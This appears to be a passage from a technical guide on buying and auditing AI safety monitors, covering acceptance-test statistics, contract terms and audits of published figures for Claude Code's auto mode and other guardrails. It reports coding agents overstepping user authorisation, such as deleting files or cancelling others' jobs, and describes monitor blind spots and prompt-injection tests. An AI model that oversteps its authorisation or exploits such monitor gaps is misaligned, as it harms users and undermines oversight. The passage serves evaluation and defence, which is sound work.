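| True false positive rate | Chance of passing with 16,642 sessions, none allowed | With 94,300 sessions, 10 allowed | With 1,000,000 sessions, 157 allowed |
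|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.014% | 10% | 23% | 93% |
| 0.009% | 22% | 76% | Over 99% |

This is the main reason to run the silent trial for a whole month. With the larger attack set and the month-long trial, a monitor with 98% recall in every family and a 0.014% false positive rate passes every test about 85% of the time. Under the normal model, those rates correspond to a d' of about 5.7, well above the 4.4 of the monitor in the running example. A vendor should therefore run a similar test privately before bidding.

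### After the purchase

The test result describes one version of the monitor, and the vendor will want to change the monitor. A contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, shows what terms a large buyer can obtain. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause took effect in October 2026 and covers products in which a language model is a material feature and processes government data. It would probably cover a language-model monitor that read an agency's transcripts.

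*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that contractors must report within seven days any material change that degrades performance or weakens safeguards. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the buyer gets no advance warning. The invented company, which has about five harmful sessions a week, would want to know about planned changes before they happened.

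GSA's clause handles replacements better. Before withdrawing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to its successor for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Thirty days is long enough to repeat the silent trial, in which a monitor with a 0.014% false positive rate would have a 93% chance of passing. In 15 days the company would see 500,000 sessions and could allow 74 false alarms, and the same monitor's chance of passing would fall to about 70%. "Reasonable efforts" is also a weak promise, so a private buyer could require that the old version stay in service until the new one passes. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short.

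A vendor may have to change its monitor because many monitors run on another company's language model, which that company can retire. In an example from Zava, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire a Claude model. That leaves time for a month's trial if the vendor tells the buyer at once, so the contract should set a deadline for passing on the notice. GSA allows five business days.

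Between full tests, the company can plant attacks in live traffic. If it plants 20 a month across the five families, it will have 60 results each quarter. It could order a full retest if the monitor misses more than five of the 60. A monitor that still had 97% recall would trigger a retest about 1% of the time, one with 90% recall would do so 56% of the time, and one with 80% recall would almost certainly do so. The company should remove most of the planted sessions from the queue before reviewers reach them, leaving only the few meant to test the reviewers.

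The company also needs the raw score of every session, flagged or not, with the time, the monitor's version and any error. It can use these records to redraw the ROC curve, sample the sessions just below the threshold and check that the threshold hasn't moved. GSA's clause gives the government the right to run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed, which is a good model for the right to plant attacks. The clause also requires a summary of the system's recorded intermediate steps, but the scores are more useful for a monitor.

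### Remedies that don't reward hiding misses

A badly designed penalty can make a monitor worse. Suppose the contract fines the vendor $1,000 for each false alarm above 180 a month. The vendor of the running example's monitor could avoid $820,000 a month in fines by raising the threshold until only 180 false alarms remained. Recall would drop from 90% to 79%, and the company would miss about two more harmful sessions a month, probably without noticing. Fining the vendor for each confirmed miss would give it a reason not to look for misses, which it is often best placed to discover.

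Penalties should therefore depend on tests that the buyer runs, and those tests should measure recall on planted attacks and false alarms at the same threshold. A vendor that finds a miss itself and promptly reports it should pay no penalty for it, but the buyer should treat concealing a miss as a serious breach. The Office of Management and Budget likewise tells agencies to consider carefully whether the metrics behind an incentive match the outcome they want.

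The buyer also has an incentive to label borderline sessions harmless, since doing so could earn it a refund. An outside reviewer should settle disputed labels once money depends on them.

Remedies can start with a repair and a retest at the vendor's expense, then move to a lower fee, suspension and termination. GSA's final clause lets the government suspend use at any time, Will reports, and caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause at 25% of the order. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June 2026 draft made contractors liable for those costs only if they had failed to fix a breach of its rules on unbiased AI after specific written notice. The government also had to disclose enough for them to understand its reasons. A vendor that fails a sealed test deserves an explanation too, but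 showing it the missed attacks would compromise the test set. An earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), avoided this problem by letting the government keep its benchmarks secret. It would be fairer to show the vendor the attacks it missed and write new ones for the retest.

### Small vendors and tuning to the test

Strict terms may drive away small vendors, who have fewer lawyers and less money to spend on a failed bid. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, urged GSA in its comments on the June draft to phase in the clause and reduce compliance burdens. The concern is fair when it comes to paperwork, so a buyer should keep the annexes short.

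It applies less to the test itself, because the buyer writes the attacks, supplies the traffic and reads the alerts, and can reuse most of that work for every bidder. The clause also lets the vendor choose its own method. A small firm with an unusual but effective monitor probably has a better chance in a sealed test than when buyers judge bidders by reputation.

Bad luck is a bigger problem, since a small firm may not survive losing a contract because of it. The company could offer every vendor two attempts on separate sets of attacks, allowing four misses per family instead of five. A monitor with 90% recall in one family would still have less than a 4% chance of passing at least one of the two attempts. One with 98% recall in every family would pass about 94% of the time, up from 91% with a single attempt. The second attempt would require another 515 attacks.

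A stronger objection is that any published target encourages vendors to optimize for the test instead of for detecting harm. They will train on whatever they believe the five families contain, and recall on everything else may suffer. The secret family and fresh attacks for each retest reduce this problem but can't remove it, because over several contracts vendors will learn what a buyer's attacks tend to look like. The company could change who writes the attacks from year to year, and add real attacks discovered after the vendor locked its monitor. Some tuning is welcome, because a vendor that studies the family names in Annex C and builds a monitor that catches new attacks of those kinds has met the company's need.

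## Auditing a claim of perfect recall and negligible false positives

A full acceptance test takes weeks and needs the vendor's cooperation. Before paying for one, a buyer can check the figures the vendor has already published, since arithmetic alone is enough to reject some claims.

### Eight checks, in order

The first six checks need only a spreadsheet and some answers from the vendor. The last two need access to the monitor or its logs.

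1. Ask for the raw counts: harmful cases flagged and missed, harmless cases flagged and passed, and cases left out.
2. Find out what the vendor counted as one case and as a flag, and whether both error rates come from one threshold, locked before the test.
3. Compute a confidence bound for each rate.
4. Check that a sample of the stated size could have produced each percentage.
5. Count the distinct attacks, and compute the bound on recall again from that number.
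6. Ask who chose and labelled the cases, whether they could see the monitor's output, and whether the vendor had tuned the monitor on the same cases.
7. Work out how many alerts the claimed rates imply for real traffic, and compare that with the logs of a trial or an existing customer.
8. Retest the monitor on sealed cases that the vendor has never seen.

Some findings refute a claim. Others leave it unproved, and the monitor may still be as good as the vendor says.

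| Finding | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| One confirmed miss of a kind that the claim covers | Refutes 100% recall |
| More false alarms in the logs than the claimed rate could plausibly produce | Refutes the false positive rate for that traffic |
| A percentage that the stated sample cannot produce | Refutes the description of the test, though perhaps not the performance |
| A perfect score on 29 attacks | Leaves any claim above about 90% recall unproved |
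| Recall and false positive rate from different thresholds | Leaves the combination unproved |
| Hundreds of test cases made from a few attacks | Leaves high recall unproved |
| Labels from people who had seen the monitor's output | Leaves both rates unproved |
| No counts, or a refusal to supply them | Leaves everything unproved |

Refuting a claim takes far fewer cases than proving it. A monitor with 99% recall would miss three or more of 60 attacks only about 2% of the time, so three misses in 60 are good evidence against a 99% claim. If the monitor's true recall is 90%, a test of that size will produce three or more misses about 95% of the time. Proving 99% recall takes at least 299 attacks. A buyer who can run only a small sealed test should therefore use it to try to refute the claim.

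For the seventh check, suppose a vendor claims a false positive rate of 0.01%. The invented company should then see about 100 false alarms in a month of 1,000,000 sessions. If its reviewers confirm 150 false alarms, the claim is almost certainly false for this traffic, provided the false alarms are independent. If the monitor raises 60 alerts in total, the false positive rate is within the claim, but recall is unknown.

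### Percentages that a sample cannot produce

A monitor can only miss a whole number of cases. If it misses k of n, its miss rate is k/n, and a percentage p reported to one decimal place is possible only if some whole number k satisfies

(p − 0.05) n / 100 ≤ k ≤ (p + 0.05) n / 100

With 52 cases, only 53 of the 1,001 percentages from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible, so a number picked at random would fail the check about 95% of the time. With 1,000 cases or more, every percentage is possible and the check is useless. (Nick Brown and James Heathers proposed a similar check for averages in psychology papers, which they called the GRIM test.)

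For example, Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks a coding agent's actions, missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so no whole number of misses gives 6.6%. Leaving out some of the cases doesn't explain the figure either, because the smallest sample that can produce 6.6% has 61 cases.

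Anthropic may have run each case several times and averaged the results. Producing the reported figure this way would take at least seven runs per case (24 misses in 364). Ten runs couldn't produce it, since 34 misses in 520 round to 6.5% and 35 to 6.7%. Anthropic may also have used a different version of the test set for this figure, or averaged the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". None of these would be misconduct, and the figure could well be a fair estimate. But each explanation implies a different confidence bound, so a buyer should ask for the counts.

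### Anthropic's March 2026 figures for auto mode

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both together:

| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
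|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The bottom row describes the deployed system. The 0.4% is about 40 blocked calls, so the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. The 17% is consistent with nine misses in 52, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 8% to 30%. At the top of that range, auto mode would let through nearly twice as many dangerous actions as it would at 17%. The 5.7% is consistent with 57 misses in the 1,000 synthetic attempts, which gives an interval of about 4% to 7% if the attempts are independent. Anthropic describes the main types of attempt, such as pushing code to an untrusted server or hiding a password in a web address, but doesn't say how many distinct attacks there were.

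The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also discards about 11% of the correct flags on the overeager actions, if the 6.6% figure is right, and 4% of those on the synthetic leaks. Filters usually lose some correct flags, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the loss.

The false positive rate is per tool call. Auto mode allows file reads, and edits inside the project folder, without consulting the classifier. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include these actions. If they made up half of the calls, the classifier's own false positive rate would be 0.8%.

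Anthropic took the 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this same set, which makes the 6.6% optimistic. The 17% may still be accurate, but only for overreach that people notice.

One customer's logs allow a rough version of the seventh check. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial. At 0.4% per call, false alarms alone would affect 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 classified calls. So the logs fit the claimed rate if Gusto's sessions are about that long, and suggest a lower rate if they are much longer. Anthropic presents the 10% as evidence that the classifier catches real problems without slowing legitimate tasks. It is weak evidence for either, because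 every denial could be a false alarm. Gusto would need to have someone read a sample of the denials to estimate how many were.

### The August 2026 figures

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August and published new evidence for it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The best-documented part is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

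Anthropic also says that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. These numbers are enough to rebuild the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Every total agrees with the published figures. In the table, auto mode missed 4% of the commands that testers refused and 12% of those they approved, so the commands that people caught were also easier for the classifier to catch. A test set drawn partly from actions that employees denied, like the 52 cases from March, will therefore probably make auto mode's recall look too high.

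Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the testers saw. If all 1,053 were different, auto mode's recall on such commands is at least 87%. If the researchers reused 20 commands and auto mode blocked about 18 of them, the lower bound falls to 72%.

The comparison with people may understate how careful developers are on real projects, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. But testers got much worse over long sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Being more careful seems unlikely to close the gap of 75 percentage points between testers and auto mode.

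Willison (2026) points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for August, and it had changed the classifier since March. A vendor who combined August's 89% detection rate with March's 0.4% false positive rate would be quoting figures from two versions of the product.

#### Misses after outside testing

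Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. This figure covers both the attacks Anthropic had studied and a second set it never saw. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on that set was also 12%, the new one would be about 8%.

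So most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks, which a retest on the shared attacks alone could not have shown. Anthropic published no counts for this work, so outside readers can't calculate a confidence interval for either rate. Anthropic also warns against applying the 7% to real traffic.

#### No success in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection (planted instructions). None of the 720 attempts, which were 72 scenarios run ten times each, succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running in auto mode. The true success rate is at most about 0.4% if every attempt is an independent case, or about 4% if each scenario counts only once. The second bound is safer for a buyer who expects new scenarios.

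The wording doesn't make clear whether the three models faced 720 attempts each or 720 in total, but the possible-percentage check suggests 720 each. The same evaluation reports success rates of 5.83% and 19.03% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in two modes, which match 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. It reports an average of 0.09% for the Claude models without auto mode. With 720 attempts in total, even one success would give 0.14%, whereas two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 for each of three models) give 0.09%.

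Without auto mode, the Claude models resisted all but two of 2,160 attacks. Auto mode therefore had at most a couple of successful attacks to stop, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well it stops them. Even if auto mode did nothing, a second round of 2,160 attempts at the same success rate would have about a 14% chance of producing no successes. With auto mode on, the result of zero successful attacks reflects the models and auto mode together, against attacks that Trajectory Labs had optimised for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

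Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that, within weeks, an outside researcher reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of five runs. Anthropic's result for its 72 scenarios can still be correct, but a vendor would be wrong to restate it as "auto mode stops all prompt injection."

#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

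Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flagged a session in auto mode 2.6 times as often as one with manual approval, serious harm would be equally common in both modes. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have different habits or less dangerous work. The result agrees with the experiment on paid testers, but it couldn't support the claim by itself.

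### Independent tests of auto mode

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, published the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests that were clear about the user's aim but often vague about its limits, such as a request to clean up "my stale job" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. For each request, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised. They ran the requests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in sealed containers and examined each of the 253 actions that would have changed something:

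| Task | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 (7%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Deleting code branches | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| All tasks | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, with a 95% interval of 74% to 87%, and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Across all actions, it was about as likely to block a safe action as an unsafe one, so its d' on this test was about zero. It did much better than chance on actions that cancelled jobs, but 78 of the 115 misses were actions that deleted stored files.

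An outside test needs the same audit as a vendor's. Ji and colleagues give a false positive rate of 29.5% for restarting services. No whole number out of the 40 safe actions gives 29.5%, but 13 out of 44 does, so they seem to have divided by all the actions in that task, including the four unsafe ones. They also say that the intervals 83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9% don't overlap, but they do. Neither error affects the main result.

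The miss rate would probably remain high even if some labels were wrong. A language model, Claude Opus, judged each action against the rule, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. At the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of the 253 labels would be in doubt. If all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

The test has fewer distinct cases than its size suggests. The 32 requests about cancelling jobs, for instance, share only four sets of authorised targets. The intervals account for similarity between actions from the same request, but not between requests, so they are probably too narrow. Retries also inflated the false positive count, because the agent sometimes repeated a blocked command one target at a time.

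### Why both sets of figures can be true

A miss rate of 81% is well outside the 8% to 30% interval around Anthropic's figure, so chance doesn't explain the difference between the two tests, which measured different things.

Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which an agent occasionally went too far. Telling the two kinds of target apart is the hard part of Ji's test, and it is also what auto mode does worst. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands, so it often can't determine whose job an agent is about to cancel.

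Some of the gap arises because the classifier doesn't check every action. In 93 of the 253 actions, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Anthropic reasons that people can review these edits through version control. In Ji's test, however, the folder also held the files that listed jobs and stored objects, so an edit could directly delete a job or object. All 51 unsafe edits counted as misses. Without the edits, the miss rate is 70% (64 of 91) and the false positive rate is 32% (22 of 69). A buyer should use the 70% miss rate to assess the classifier's judgment and the 81% rate, which includes the edits, to assess how many unsafe actions get through.

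Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Auto mode catches most dangerous actions in the normal work of Anthropic's employees, but it misses more than 17% of them in the kind of work Ji tested. If one in ten of a company's dangerous actions resembled those in Ji's test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, auto mode would miss about 23% of them. A company whose agents manage shared clusters should expect a miss rate closer to Ji's.

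Auto mode also made little difference to whether the agent finished Ji's tasks safely. The agent safely finished 42 of 128 tasks (32.8%) with auto mode and 38 (29.7%) without any permission checks, a difference that could easily be chance.

A later paper, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), tested auto mode on harm that the text of a command doesn't reveal. In each of 102 tasks, a user asks an agent to run an ordinary tool whose code also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe twins. On a second benchmark of 682 tasks, in which the danger takes other forms, 14.8% ended in harm.

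Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so these aren't error rates for the product Anthropic sells. The share of tasks that end in harm also isn't a miss rate, since an agent may avoid the harm without being blocked. But the test supports Willison's doubt, raised in August, that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from running a malicious package that looks like a routine download. If a dangerous command and a safe one have identical text, a classifier that sees only the text has to treat them alike, however capable it is.

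Wu and colleagues built an alternative that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the approver what changed. When it replaced auto mode's classifier, harm on the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They were testing their own system, and no attacker in the test tried to get around it. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that a buyer should ask what information a monitor receives before asking for higher recall.

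### Two claims that a regulator examined

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising. Its complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) concerns a tool that identifies AI-written text. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy and aimed the tool mainly at marketers and other people who write ordinary prose, but the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on such prose.

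Two Norwegian students made the model for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. Sivesind and Winje's model card, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, reports 98.2% accuracy for this version on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT. According to the complaint, on non-academic text the best accuracy in the students' tests was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of AI-written text.

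The tool's tested accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%, against the advertised 98.3%. News of the case usually reduces this to "98% claimed, 53% in testing", partly because an FTC press release called the 53% an accuracy rate, but that figure is recall, the share of AI-written texts the tool caught. If the 74.5% and 53% came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The complaint says that the tool does "barely better than a coin toss" on AI-written marketing text. That fairly describes its recall, but a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing.

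Several of the checks would have shown that the claim was unreliable without new testing. The 98.3% was measured on the wrong kind of text, and the model's developers had posted weaker results online. Reporting accuracy also hid the false positive rate. On the research abstracts, the model card's precision of 96.8% and recall of 99.7% imply that the model labelled about 3.3% of human-written abstracts as AI-written. At that rate, a university that checked 3,000 human-written abstracts would wrongly accuse about 100 authors.

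The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of such a product unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence afterwards. The order applies only to Workado, but any buyer can ask a vendor for the evidence behind an advertised figure, and the claim is unproved if the vendor can't produce it.

The FTC's case against Evolv, which makes AI-powered weapon scanners, involved a claim closer to perfect recall and negligible false positives. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised its scanners as detecting all weapons and ignoring harmless personal items. In October 2022 a scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

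If that account is right, the missed knife disproves the claim to detect "all weapons", however many other weapons the scanner caught. The 50% false alarm rate resulted from the school's attempt to catch more knives. A scanner may ignore laptops at one setting and detect knives at another, but Evolv advertised both at once. Under its settlement with the FTC, Evolv had to let certain schools cancel their contracts and may not misrepresent its accuracy, false alarm rates or test results. The FTC acted two years after the stabbing, so schools that waited for a regulator had no answer until then.

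New York's police tried the same scanners in the subway in 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, or 4.29%. The scans also found 12 knives, according to City Limits. If each knife caused one alarm, 9% of the alarms were correct. False alarms on 4.29% of scans are not negligible for most purposes, since a station that scanned 10,000 people a day would wrongly stop about 430 of them. Recall is unknown because nobody knows how many of the people scanned were carrying guns.

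### Comparisons of security products and AI guardrails

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, tests security products by imitating the methods of known hacking groups and recording which steps each product detects. It doesn't rank the products, but vendors have used its results to advertise "100% detection". Such a score can be accurate and still be weak evidence. The steps belong to a few simulated attacks, so they aren't independent cases, and detecting all of them is little evidence that a product would detect a group MITRE didn't imitate. If the tests include no harmless activity, a product that raises an alert for everything can also score 100%. MITRE added false positive tests in its 2024 round, which would expose such a product. A buyer who sees "100%" advertised should check the product's false positives in the same round.

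Independent comparisons of AI guardrails, the commercial and open-source filters that check a chatbot's traffic, are scarcer. The French AI safety centre CeSIA ran one in early 2025. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports its tests of products such as NVIDIA's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's LLM Guard on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 versions disguised as jailbreaks. No product had a detection rate above 80% in every category of harm. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard detected none of the plain prompts in some of the most dangerous categories, and LLM Guard also detected none of the prompts hidden by a simple text encoding.

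Some products flagged anything inside a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. A vendor could get near-perfect scores for such a product by testing it only on harmful prompts in templates and harmless prompts without them. CeSIA found the flaw because it tested both harmful and harmless prompts with and without templates, and a buyer can do the same in a sealed test.

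If the 330 plain harmful prompts were spread evenly over the 11 categories, each category had about 30. A score of zero out of 30 means that recall in that category is probably below 10%, which is enough to refute a claim of reliable detection there. That score doesn't show that the vendors lied. For example, Prompt Guard is a tool for detecting jailbreaks and injections, and CeSIA tested it on direct questions because a buyer might rely on it for those too. The versions tested are also nearly two years old.

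CeSIA found that general language models, when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, did better than the specialised products. It then combined three of the general models by vote, which raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94% in a trial on 100 prompts. If half of those prompts were harmful, the improvement was two prompts, which is far too few to show that voting helps. CeSIA calls the result preliminary. It also warns that another public comparison, the Guardrails AI Index, comes from a company whose own models are among the top performers.

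Wu and colleagues' test of coding agents included three newer guardrail models. One of them, Qwen3Guard, had a false positive rate of 0.0% on the safe twins, but only because it blocked no commands at all. Another, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8% of both the dangerous and the safe commands, so its alarms gave no information about whether a command was dangerous. Wu and colleagues' own system blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of the safe ones. That 1.0% is one command in 102, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.6%. A buyer would need a much larger sample of ordinary work before calling it negligible.
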